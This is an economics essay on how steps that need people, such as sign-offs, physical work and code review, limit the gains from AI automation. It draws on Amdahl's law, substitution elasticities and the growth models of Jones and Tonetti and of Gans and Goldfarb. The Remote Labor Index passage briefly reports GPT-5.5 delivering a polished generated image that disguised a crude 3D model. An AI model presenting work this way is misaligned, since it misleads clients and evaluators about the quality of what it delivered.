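# Human bottlenecks and the pace of AI deployment

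## What a human bottleneck is

A human bottleneck is a step that still needs a person and that limits the output or speed of the whole process. The idea is older than artificial intelligence, but AI has made it more important. Software now does a lot of office work in minutes, yet the resulting products and services often arrive only a little sooner than before, or in slightly greater numbers.

Suppose a company that makes card-payment terminals wants to add a tipping feature, and the project takes ten weeks, one step after another. The figures are invented, but the order of events is typical.

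| Step | Weeks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Product, legal and finance staff settle what the feature should do | 2 | Several people to agree |
| Engineers write the code | 3 | A screen |
| Another engineer reviews the code and merges it into the product | 1 | A screen |
| Technicians load it onto terminals in three shops and watch customers use it | 2 | Hands on site |
| The security team, the lawyers and a partner bank approve the release | 2 | Several people to agree |

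The shop trial is a physical task, one that requires someone or something to act on objects, places or bodies. The opening and closing steps are joint decisions, which become valid or workable only once several people have agreed or signed off. An AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on its own once given a task, might cut the three weeks of coding to an afternoon and could also do much of the review. But it cannot plug in a terminal, and the bank will not accept its signature. Replacing a broken infusion pump in a hospital involves the same kinds of work in different proportions. Finding and ordering the model takes a few minutes on a screen, then the hospital has to approve the budget, and then a technician has to fit the pump and test it at the bedside.

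### What does not count as one

A human bottleneck is a step that needs a person and sets the pace of the whole process. If either condition is missing, the delay has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

People do some steps because AI still does them badly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Tasks that are hard for AI are not always hard for people. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of jobs that a skilled professional does quickly and current models cannot do. These weaknesses explain why a person does a step, but not whether anyone is waiting for that person. If the terminal company needs a musician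 to write down its start-up jingle, and the musician does it on the first afternoon, the release date doesn't change. But the bank's approval would hold up the release even if an AI system could judge the risks perfectly, because the bank wants a person to be accountable for the decision.

People still do some tasks that AI could do because nobody has given those tasks to AI. For example, an engineer might spend two days writing release notes by hand when AI could write them. The adoption lag is the time between a technology being able to do a task and firms using it for that task. In this case, a manager can end the lag by giving the task to AI, without any advance in the technology.

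A step can also need a person without slowing the work, because that person has time to spare. While the two-week shop trial runs, a photographer visits one of the shops to take pictures for the manual and finishes in a day. The release date would be the same if the photographer took four days, so hiring a faster one would not make the release earlier.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish technical jobs that AI is not yet good at from workflows that firms designed before AI existed. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, for example, calls both "human bottlenecks". Both can slow a release. A better model fixes the first problem, but an old workflow may stay just as slow until someone redesigns it.

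### Capacity and latency

A step can hold up a process because its capacity is low, meaning it handles few items per week, or because its latency is high, meaning each item takes a long time to get through, waiting included. Suppose the terminal company's security team has two members, each of whom needs two and a half days to check a release. Together they check four a week, so if twelve releases are already in the queue, a new one waits three weeks before anybody opens it. Doubling the team would raise capacity to eight a week and halve the wait, and hiring enough people would remove the wait entirely. Each release would still take two and a half days to check, because one person has to read it from beginning to end.

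Adding workers can therefore increase capacity almost without limit, but it reduces latency only by shortening the time work spends in a queue. The shop trial has no queue. It lasts two weeks because the company wants to see two weekends of trade, so even a hundred technicians would not shorten it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) lists other steps like this, including laboratory experiments, shipping and regulatory approval. If an AI system designed a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years.

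Adding people can even slow work down. The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that adding staff to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Growing a team from five people to ten raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from ten to forty-five.

Speeding up the work that comes before a human bottleneck can also cause delays. If AI helps engineers produce six releases a week instead of four, but the security team still checks only four, the queue grows by two every week. Customers end up waiting longer for each feature even though engineers finish it sooner.

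### Amdahl's law

How much time can a company save by speeding up one step? The usual answer comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out why a machine with many processors disappoints its owner when part of a program has to run in sequence. His argument survives as a formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the fraction of the original time that goes to the part being improved, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Coding takes three of the terminal company's ten weeks, so p is 0.3. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 8.5 weeks, a speed-up of 1.18. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 7.3 weeks, a speed-up of 1.37. With infinitely fast coding, p/k is zero and the project takes seven weeks, a speed-up of 10/7, or 1.43. Going from tenfold to infinitely fast coding therefore saves only a day and a half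 of working time. The company would save more by keeping coding at its old speed and halving the other seven weeks, which would bring the project down to 6.5 weeks.

The travel-booking firm Agoda reports something similar. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven’t Sped up Delivery* (2026), Agoda found that individual developers produced more with AI tools, but projects sped up only modestly. It now sees specifying and verifying the work as the bottleneck. This is one company's account of itself, and the arithmetic above does not depend on it.

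The arithmetic assumes that the other steps take as long as before. They may take less time, since a firm that can code a feature in an afternoon might skip half the planning meetings, build three versions and let the staff choose. They may also take longer, because someone has to check all the extra code. And the formula applies only to steps done one after another. If the lawyers had spent the same three weeks reading the contract while the engineers coded, instant coding would have saved no time.

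Liang adapts Amdahl's argument to AI and includes the work of checking. The model breaks a task into many small decisions, and a decision is novel if the agent cannot predict what the person wants. The novel fraction takes the place of 1 − p. People have to specify the novel decisions and inspect some share of everything the agent produces, so a project twice the size takes them about twice the effort. In Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, a weaker agent left people with 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a single novel decision. A more capable agent that corrected most of its own mistakes reduced this by more than half, to 0.36, but the total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

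None of this is evidence that real work behaves this way. Liang acknowledges that the model's assumptions build in the proportionality and that the simulations only run the model. The proportionality would not hold if an agent learned a client's wishes partway through a job, which Liang considers the most likely way for the framework to fail.

An older objection to Amdahl's law came from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who pointed out in 1988 that people with faster machines usually take on bigger problems instead of running the same program in less time. The terminal company might likewise use faster coding to attempt five features instead of one. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed project, so it would then be less useful to the company's managers, and capacity limits would matter more. If the partner bank can approve ten releases a year, the company can ship at most ten a year.

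### Complements

Economists approach the same problem in terms of quantities, asking how far doing more of a task that has become cheap can make up for a shortage of another task.

An AI system can sometimes replace human work almost completely. A firm that answers routine customer emails with both staff and an AI system can shift emails to the system whenever its price drops, since either can give the customer an answer. Writing code and checking it, however, are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. A payments company has little use for a pile of unchecked code or for a reviewer with nothing to review.

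The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to checking, the firm's ratio of code to checking rises by σ percent. If σ is zero, the ratio stays fixed, which is the case Amdahl's law describes. If σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, as with the emails. If σ is below 1, they are complements and both are essential, so no amount of code makes up for having no checking.

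*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates a low σ of 0.25 for this pair of tasks. If we use that value in economists' usual formula, weight the two tasks equally at the start, and hold the amount of checking fixed, doubling the code raises finished output by about 21%. Ten times the code raises it by about 26%, and a million times the code adds almost nothing more. Checking has become what economists call a weak link, an essential task whose scarcity limits total output.

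An elasticity can change, however, because it describes how firms combined two tasks with the tools and habits they had when it was measured. Automated tests that reviewers trusted would let firms substitute code for some of the checking, and σ would rise.

### How far screen work has come

All this matters more because AI is no longer as poor at the screen work itself as it was quite recently. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. A professional had completed each one, in 28.9 hours on average. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had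 an automation rate of 2.5%.

By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety, which helped to build the index, had measured a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its score as 41.3%, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise since 2025 probably comes from better test conditions for the agents. The mid-2026 tests allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Even so, a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months is very fast.

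The index covers only part of the terminal company's table. To make projects comparable, Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labour or a team, involves dealing with the client, or can be judged only after some time. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but they remove the shop trial and the meetings at the start and end. Even if an agent scored 100%, the company would still have to wait two weeks for the bank.

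Even the scoring needs people. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that the humans had passed. For one architecture job, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the model file to catch that. In the original study, evaluators needed about eleven minutes per deliverable, which is short compared with 28.9 hours of work. But Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluation to take longer as the agents improved, since bad work is quick to reject.

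Demirer and his co-authors expect better AI to ease many of the bottlenecks they found, and Eastwood passes on the advice that firms should meanwhile shrink their teams and move people to the steps where work piles up. On that view, the bottlenecks are only delays. But the bank's signature, which can take up to two weeks, also gives somebody outside the company the power to refuse. Will better machines and reorganised firms remove human bottlenecks, or will some of them last and protect people? If some do, will they protect people's wages or their say over what gets released?

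## How much the economy gains when only some tasks are automated

The arithmetic of the terminal company's project also applies to a whole economy, except that an economy can adjust when one kind of work becomes cheap. The project needed a fixed amount of each step. In an economy, people change jobs, firms buy different machines, and customers spend what they save on something else. Estimates of how much AI will add to national income vary enormously with the assumption made about how far cheap tasks can make up for expensive ones.

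*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate the gains from partial automation. Jones and Tonetti, both Stanford economists, measure how much automation contributed to American growth after 1950 and use the result to simulate the coming decades. They are still revising the paper, and released a newer version in November through the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Unless the text names another version, the figures below come from the March 2026 version, and they warn on its title page that the numbers may change.

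### Tasks, workers and machines

Jones and Tonetti treat output as the product of a long, fixed list of complementary tasks, with σ below 1. Within any single task, though, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

In a car plant, either a robot or a person can do the spot welding, but extra welds can't make up for a missing windscreen. A firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper per unit of output. It automates a task when machines improve enough, or wages rise enough, to make the machine cheaper.

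So if automation proceeds smoothly, replacing people with machines adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch. On the day the carmaker replaces the welder, the robot costs as much per weld as the welder did, so the carmaker saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because robots improve much faster than welders do.

### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Before simulating anything, Jones and Tonetti work out how much total output would rise in an extreme case where machines could do certain tasks in unlimited quantities and everything else stayed the same.

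Divide the economy's tasks into two groups. Group A will become infinitely productive, and group B will not change. If r stands for (1 − σ)/σ, economists' usual formula for total output Y is

Y^(−r) = a × A^(−r) + b × B^(−r)

Here A and B are the quantities the two groups produce, and a and b are fixed weights. When σ is 0.5, r is 1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = a/A + b/B. Whenever σ is below 1, r is positive, so if either group produces little, its term on the right is large and output Y is low.

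The derivation then takes three steps:

1. In competitive markets, a group's cost share equals its term's share of the right-hand side. If group A has a cost share of s, its term makes up s of the total and group B's term makes up 1 − s.
2. As A grows without limit, A^(−r) shrinks to zero and group A's term disappears. The right-hand side falls to 1 − s times its old value, and so does Y^(−r).
3. Raising both sides to the power −1/r turns this back into output:

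new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula is useful because it needs only two numbers, the cost share of the tasks and σ. For code and checking with equal weights and a σ of 0.25, it gives 1.26, which means a gain of at most about 26%, however much extra code is produced.

The table shows how many times larger output becomes for three sets of tasks.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Cost share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
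|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer if σ were 0.5, and less than 1% richer at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so its share of GDP, s, is one-third. If cognitive work were unlimited and free, output would rise by 19% at σ = 0.3 (they print 18%, having rounded down), 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

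*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, gives the same 19% as the gain from replacing half of all inputs. Its author is the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's own essay on the subject. A cost share of one-half would give 35% at σ = 0.3 and 19% at σ = 0.2. The blog Bayesian Investor reports a σ of 0.2 from a version of the paper that Jones was presenting in mid-2026, so the authors seem to have moved towards an even lower σ.

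At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive work raises total output by 14%, and multiplying it by ten raises total output by 18.9%, almost the full 19% gain from making it infinite. Beyond that point, a more capable AI system doing the same tasks adds almost nothing, and further gains have to come from automating more tasks. Those gains get larger as automation nears completion. Extending it from 95% of costs to 99% would double total output, from 3.6 times its original level to 7.2 times.

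### What the formula leaves out

At σ = 0.5 the gain is 1/(1 − s), which has the same form as Amdahl's limit for an infinitely fast step. But in Amdahl's project the engineers' saved weeks shorten the whole job, while this formula assumes that the people who used to do the newly automated tasks stop contributing. Jones and Tonetti hold everything else constant to keep the example simple, but a third of the economy's inputs would be unlikely to stay idle permanently.

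Suppose instead that all the former cognitive workers move into the tasks that still need people. Cognitive work used half of all labour (measured by pay), so the labour in the remaining human tasks doubles. Capital stays fixed. The remaining terms are one-third for capital and one-third for labour, and doubling the labour multiplies its term by 2^(−7/3), or about 0.2:

(1/3 + 1/3 × 2^(−7/3))^(−3/7) = 1.48

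The gain is now about 48% instead of 19%. This calculation extends the formula and does not come from Jones and Tonetti. It slightly overstates the gain because it assumes that a former tax adviser lays bricks as well as a bricklayer. But firms would probably add machines and buildings for the extra workers to use. If the capital in the remaining tasks doubled too, output would reach about 2.4 times its original level.

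This omission matters more as machines take over more tasks. If people do all the work in an economy, then 95% of the tasks become free and the whole workforce moves to the remaining 5%, each remaining task has twenty times as many workers. Output then rises 72-fold, rather than the 3.6-fold it would rise if workers didn't move. Moving people this way relieves a shortage of capacity but does little to reduce latency.

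The choice of s is also questionable. The 2% for software reflects only what the country spends on software now. If cheap code lets firms write programs that do the work of accountants and schedulers, s should also include those workers' pay, which would move it towards a third. The software example shows how little a country gains from getting more of what its programs already do, so it is a poor guide to what AI coding agents will add.

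Some benefits of AI barely show up in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI-assisted medical research gave people decades more of healthy life, it could eventually matter more for human well-being than any effect of AI on growth.

### The evidence for a low σ

The gain from free cognitive work is 19% if σ is 0.3 but 50% if it is 0.5, so the evidence for 0.3 matters. Jones and Tonetti begin with studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines in general. Gechert and colleagues reviewed that literature in 2022 and argued for a mean elasticity of 0.3. Other recent estimates are higher, at 0.4 to 0.5 (Alwyn Young) and 0.5 to 0.7 (Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval).

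These published estimates are all upper limits for σ. When wages rise, firms use more of their existing machines and also hand whole tasks over to machines for the first time. The estimates capture both responses, but σ covers only the first. An upper limit of 0.7 doesn't rule out 0.5, and the choice of 0.3 relies on the lowest estimate in the group. The value of 0.25 estimated for writing and checking code gives that choice some support, though it comes from one industry and one pair of tasks.

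The other evidence is the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have kept shifting their spending towards it. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers became so cheap that they take a smaller share of income even though the economy uses vastly more of them. They were also taking over new tasks during those years, which on its own should have pushed the share up, so the fall is fairly strong evidence that σ is below 1, though we can't tell from it whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6.

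Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers were held back because, although they invert matrices very quickly, people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may soon make those decisions too. In the model, that would move them from human tasks to automated ones, increasing s without raising σ. Much of the argument between optimists and sceptics is about how fast the list of automated tasks will grow, even when they appear to be arguing about σ.

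### Baumol's cost disease

The calculations so far give a one-off rise in the level of output. Growth afterwards depends on a pattern that the economist William Baumol described in 1967, known as Baumol's cost disease. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up a growing share. When food becomes cheap, people spend the savings on things like nursing and teaching, which have not become cheaper, rather than on much more food.

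In an invented example, an economy spends half its income on screen work and half on hands-on care. The output of screen work grows by 10% a year, the output of care grows by 1%, and σ is 0.3. At first the economy grows by 5.5% a year, the average of the two. But screen work keeps getting cheaper, and its share of spending falls. After ten years the share is 12% and growth is down to 2.1%. After twenty years the share is 2% and growth is 1.2%, even though the output of screen work is still growing by 10% a year.

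If some tasks always need people, economic growth falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest several that seem likely to stay human for decades, including two physical tasks, looking after a dementia patient through a confused night and rewiring an old building, and one joint decision, negotiating a delicate business deal. If such tasks made up 5% of the total, the economy would become several times richer as machines took over the rest, and would then grow only as fast as carers, electricians and negotiators got better at their work.

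Machines have been replacing people for two centuries, yet economic growth has not faded. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, offers one explanation, using a forerunner of Jones and Tonetti's model. Automated goods become cheaper, which shrinks their share of spending, but machines also keep taking over new tasks, which enlarges it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, these two effects can balance. Growth then stays steady, and about a third of income goes to capital even when people do only a small share of the tasks.

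Aghion and colleagues also discuss an alternative explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people invent new tasks for themselves about as fast as machines take over old ones. Either process could produce the steady growth of the twentieth century, but they have different implications for the future, because people might still be inventing new tasks when there are no old ones left to automate.

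### What past automation contributed

Aghion and colleagues assumed a pace of automation, but Jones and Tonetti try to measure it. They want to explain total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and machines do not account for. In American private business, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

To do this they need to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical office collects that data. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list essential tasks in each industry that people did in 1950 and that people or machines still do today. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in a series of years. According to its answers, machines did about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, 1.7%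 of the remaining human tasks were automated each year.

The results that follow depend heavily on that 1.7% automation rate. The official data imply that the productivity of labour's overall contribution grew by 2.3% a year. Some of this growth came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. In the model, that effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, or 1.7%/0.7 = 2.4%. Subtracting it from 2.3% leaves −0.1%, so people's improvement at their own tasks, together with every other source of productivity growth, added roughly zero at most. Nearly all the growth must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

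Jones and Tonetti also consider what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, again because of the cost disease. Better machines would have made the automated third of tasks almost free, capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% in 1950 to practically zero by 2023 (it actually rose to 42%), and further improvements to those machines would barely have mattered. The losses are smaller in single industries, at 57% for motor vehicles, 50% for retail and 20% for computers, partly because in those estimates automation stops in 1987 instead of 1950.

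The 87% figure depends heavily on σ. It drops to 57% at σ = 0.1, which would still be most of the growth, and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. The bigger weakness is the automation rate. If ChatGPT's estimate were twice the true rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The method would then no longer show that machines drove growth at all, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. In the January version of the paper, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, but this would not catch an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

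Another problem is that the model's list of tasks is fixed, so it can't treat computer repair, which nobody did in 1930, as a new task. Jones and Tonetti instead treat innovation as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. Jones and Tonetti chose this approach because, when tasks are complements, a longer list means more weak links. Adding a task could therefore make the economy poorer, which is an odd way to represent progress. They also looked at a richer model that allows for new kinds of goods, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

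Assuming a fixed list of tasks could lead to overestimating or underestimating the gains from AI. Checking an AI agent's work and getting it approved are new human tasks that would hold growth back. But firms also drop tasks. A company that can test its terminals thoroughly in simulation might stop running shop trials, so it would not need to automate the technicians' visits.

### Two simulations of the future

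To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms and governments spend part of output on producing ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. This loop speeds up growth, but the tasks that still need humans limit it.

The simulation starts in 2020 and covers two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines everywhere start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

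If the historical pattern continues, growth in income per person rises gradually from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. By 2060, income is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%, which amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Jones and Tonetti also compare three assumptions about how far automation eventually goes: machines take over every task, they never take over the last 3%, or they approach full automation without ever reaching it. The first eventually leads to explosive growth and the second to near-stagnation, but growth is practically the same in all three cases for the first 75 years.

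If machines everywhere improve like computers, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Land and energy would run short long before then, so the model is no longer realistic at that point. It is still useful for showing that a dramatic acceleration in growth can take decades. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a later run of both simulations. The gain over trend in the historical case rises from 13% to 15%, and growth in the fast case reaches 13%.

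The fast simulation's starting point is a problem, however, because income grows at 4.2% a year from the outset, about twice the paper's figure for the actual economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff completed mostly in June, found that AI's effects on total productivity growth still appeared small, and that most firms were using it lightly or not at all. The economy has not begun to behave like the computer industry. If it does so in the future, the dates in the simulation will be correspondingly later.

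The long-run result depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If total output rises by 1%, the extra research and better machines it pays for eventually raise income per person by Φ%. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, because each round of this loop is stronger than the last, and settles down if Φ is below 1. They estimate Φ at 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business as a whole. The second estimate is close to the threshold and depends on the automation rate that ChatGPT supplied. In the January version, the historical pattern gave a Φ above 1.

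Yet the forecast for the next few decades changed little. Jones and Tonetti put the gain over trend by 2060 at 19% in January and 13% in March. We can't tell from the data whether growth eventually explodes, but the model's forecast for the next forty years is much the same either way, as long as the historical pattern holds.

### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

The history of earlier inventions is one reason to expect gradual change. Jones points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. None of these visibly raised the long-run growth rate. They may have kept it from falling, in which case AI might only keep growth at 2% for another few decades. Jones calls this his pessimistic scenario and doesn't consider it the most likely.

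Bayesian Investor, a blogger, rejects the comparison in a July 2026 post, arguing that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when developers moved from systems that each did one job to systems that apply what they learn on one job to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, including physical ones, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, energy and other material limits would hold the economy back, and σ between human and automated tasks would no longer matter.

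The post keeps Jones and Tonetti's equations and argues that putting faster automation into their model should produce faster growth, which the fast simulation suggests is right. Its criticism of their data also looks sound for screen work. A sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year. But screen work is only the first third of the economy. Making all of it free raises output by 19% at σ = 0.3, or perhaps 50% once people have changed jobs, and sustained annual growth near 30% also requires general-purpose robots. Bayesian Investor expects those robots around the end of the decade and acknowledges that this date probably explains nearly all of the disagreement with Jones.

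Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of the model. He observes that almost nothing in it is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. One of his complaints is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas inventors have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding production back, because that is most profitable. This is a good argument about robots that can fit an infusion pump, but a weaker one about the bank's approval, because the bank wants somebody to be accountable and no invention can provide that. Past inventors also had reasons to work on bottlenecks, so the historical rate already includes some of the effect of their efforts.

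Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, a kind of labour that firms can multiply by investing in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, however, a digital worker would behave much like any other machine, because it would do a task in place of a person and firms could buy more of it. Adding digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that the model now reserves for people, so the effect again depends on how fast the list of automated tasks grows.

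Coey's more troubling question is whether the numbers the model treats as fixed will stay fixed. Two of them describe how hard it is to find new ideas, and AI could change both by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The model also groups ideas about AI with all other ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research. He concedes that listing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

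Other economists' forecasts for the near future also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are more optimistic. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within ten to fifteen years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation.

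*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' predictions and found that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. Two people can expect the same AI system in 2030 and still disagree about how much work will be held up waiting for a nurse, an electrician or someone's approval.

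Jones expects large changes over a few decades. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his published essay, Jones (2026) writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, but he warns that AI's dangers may arrive sooner than its benefits. (He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay.) Even the slower rates in these forecasts would break with history. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 4.5%, the middle of Moll and Imas's range, doubles in 16.

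## Why one remaining human task can hold back a whole job

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm buys each task separately from a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Real firms mostly hire people for whole jobs, in which each person divides the working day among several tasks. When software takes over some of those tasks, the person has more time for the rest, which changes the value of the remaining tasks.

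### O-ring production

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets, even though thousands of other parts worked. According to the blog post *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015), the accident inspired a theory that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. In his model, the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together to give the quality of the product, so one badly done task spoils the result.

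Kremer measured quality as the share of a product's full value that survives a task. A product that goes through ten tasks keeps about 90% of its value if each task preserves 99%, but about 60% if each preserves 95%.

The same arithmetic shows how one human task can hold back a job. Suppose a job has four tasks and each preserves 90% of the value, which leaves 66%. Machines that did three of them perfectly would raise this to 90%, and after that only doing the fourth task better could raise it further. The fourth task also matters more than before. Improving it from 90% to 95% would have added 3.6 percentage points when people did everything, but adds 5 points once the other three are perfect. David Autor argued in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, that when automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become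 more valuable.

### More time for the remaining tasks

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) restates Kremer's theory, in which a firm's output is its workers' individual outputs multiplied together. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb apply the same multiplication to the tasks within one worker's job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the economist Alex Imas's blog, explains their model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours it gets. For any task, the firm can instead rent a machine that works at a fixed quality. The worker then spreads the freed hours over the remaining tasks and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

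Suppose a technician at the terminal company spends an eight-hour day on four tasks: reading fault reports, ordering parts, repairing terminals and writing up the repairs. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Two hours on each task gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The table shows what happens as machines of quality θ take over the tasks, if the machines cost nothing.

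| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Automating one more task pays if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 18.96 × θ | 1.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 × θ² | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 × θ³ | 8 |

The first machine can raise output even if it is less than half as good as the technician, who was working at quality 2. With that task gone, the technician can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three, and the product of their qualities rises from 8 to almost 19. When only one task is left, the technician spends the whole day on it and reaches quality 8, so a machine that takes it over raises output only if its quality is above 8, four times the technician's original level.

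The numbers are only an illustration. Gans and Goldfarb's model allows any number of tasks and any rate at which hours turn into quality, and in it the firm pays rent for each machine.

Both versions assume that twice the time gives twice the quality. That may be roughly true of a difficult diagnosis, but spending longer on the partner bank's signature doesn't improve it. If quality rose only with the square root of the hours, the first machine would have to be 65% as good as the technician, instead of 42%. If extra time made no difference, the machine would have to be as good as the technician, and the focus mechanism would disappear.

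The freed hours might also go to the wrong tasks. In the 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a software engineer who uses the time AI frees from documentation and routine debugging to refine a favourite tool. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, finds that hourly contracts can't stop workers from putting extra time into the tasks they enjoy, which gives firms a reason to automate those tasks too.

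### Why exposure scores mislead

Economists often measure a job's exposure to AI by counting the tasks that AI could speed up. In a 2023 paper called *GPTs are GPTs*, which Imas's post discusses, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. They found that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. The paper states clearly that exposure doesn't mean replacement, but many readers assumed that an "80% exposed" job would shrink by 80%.

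The technician's four tasks are identical in the model, so scoring each task separately would give all four the same score. Yet a machine of quality 1 is worth using for the first task the firm automates and not for any of the others. This is Gans and Goldfarb's first result, that automating one task changes the return to automating the next. It requires the tasks to be complements, and here it also depends on the worker shifting time between them. If the four qualities were added instead of multiplied, each of the first three machines would contribute the same amount regardless of how many the firm already had.

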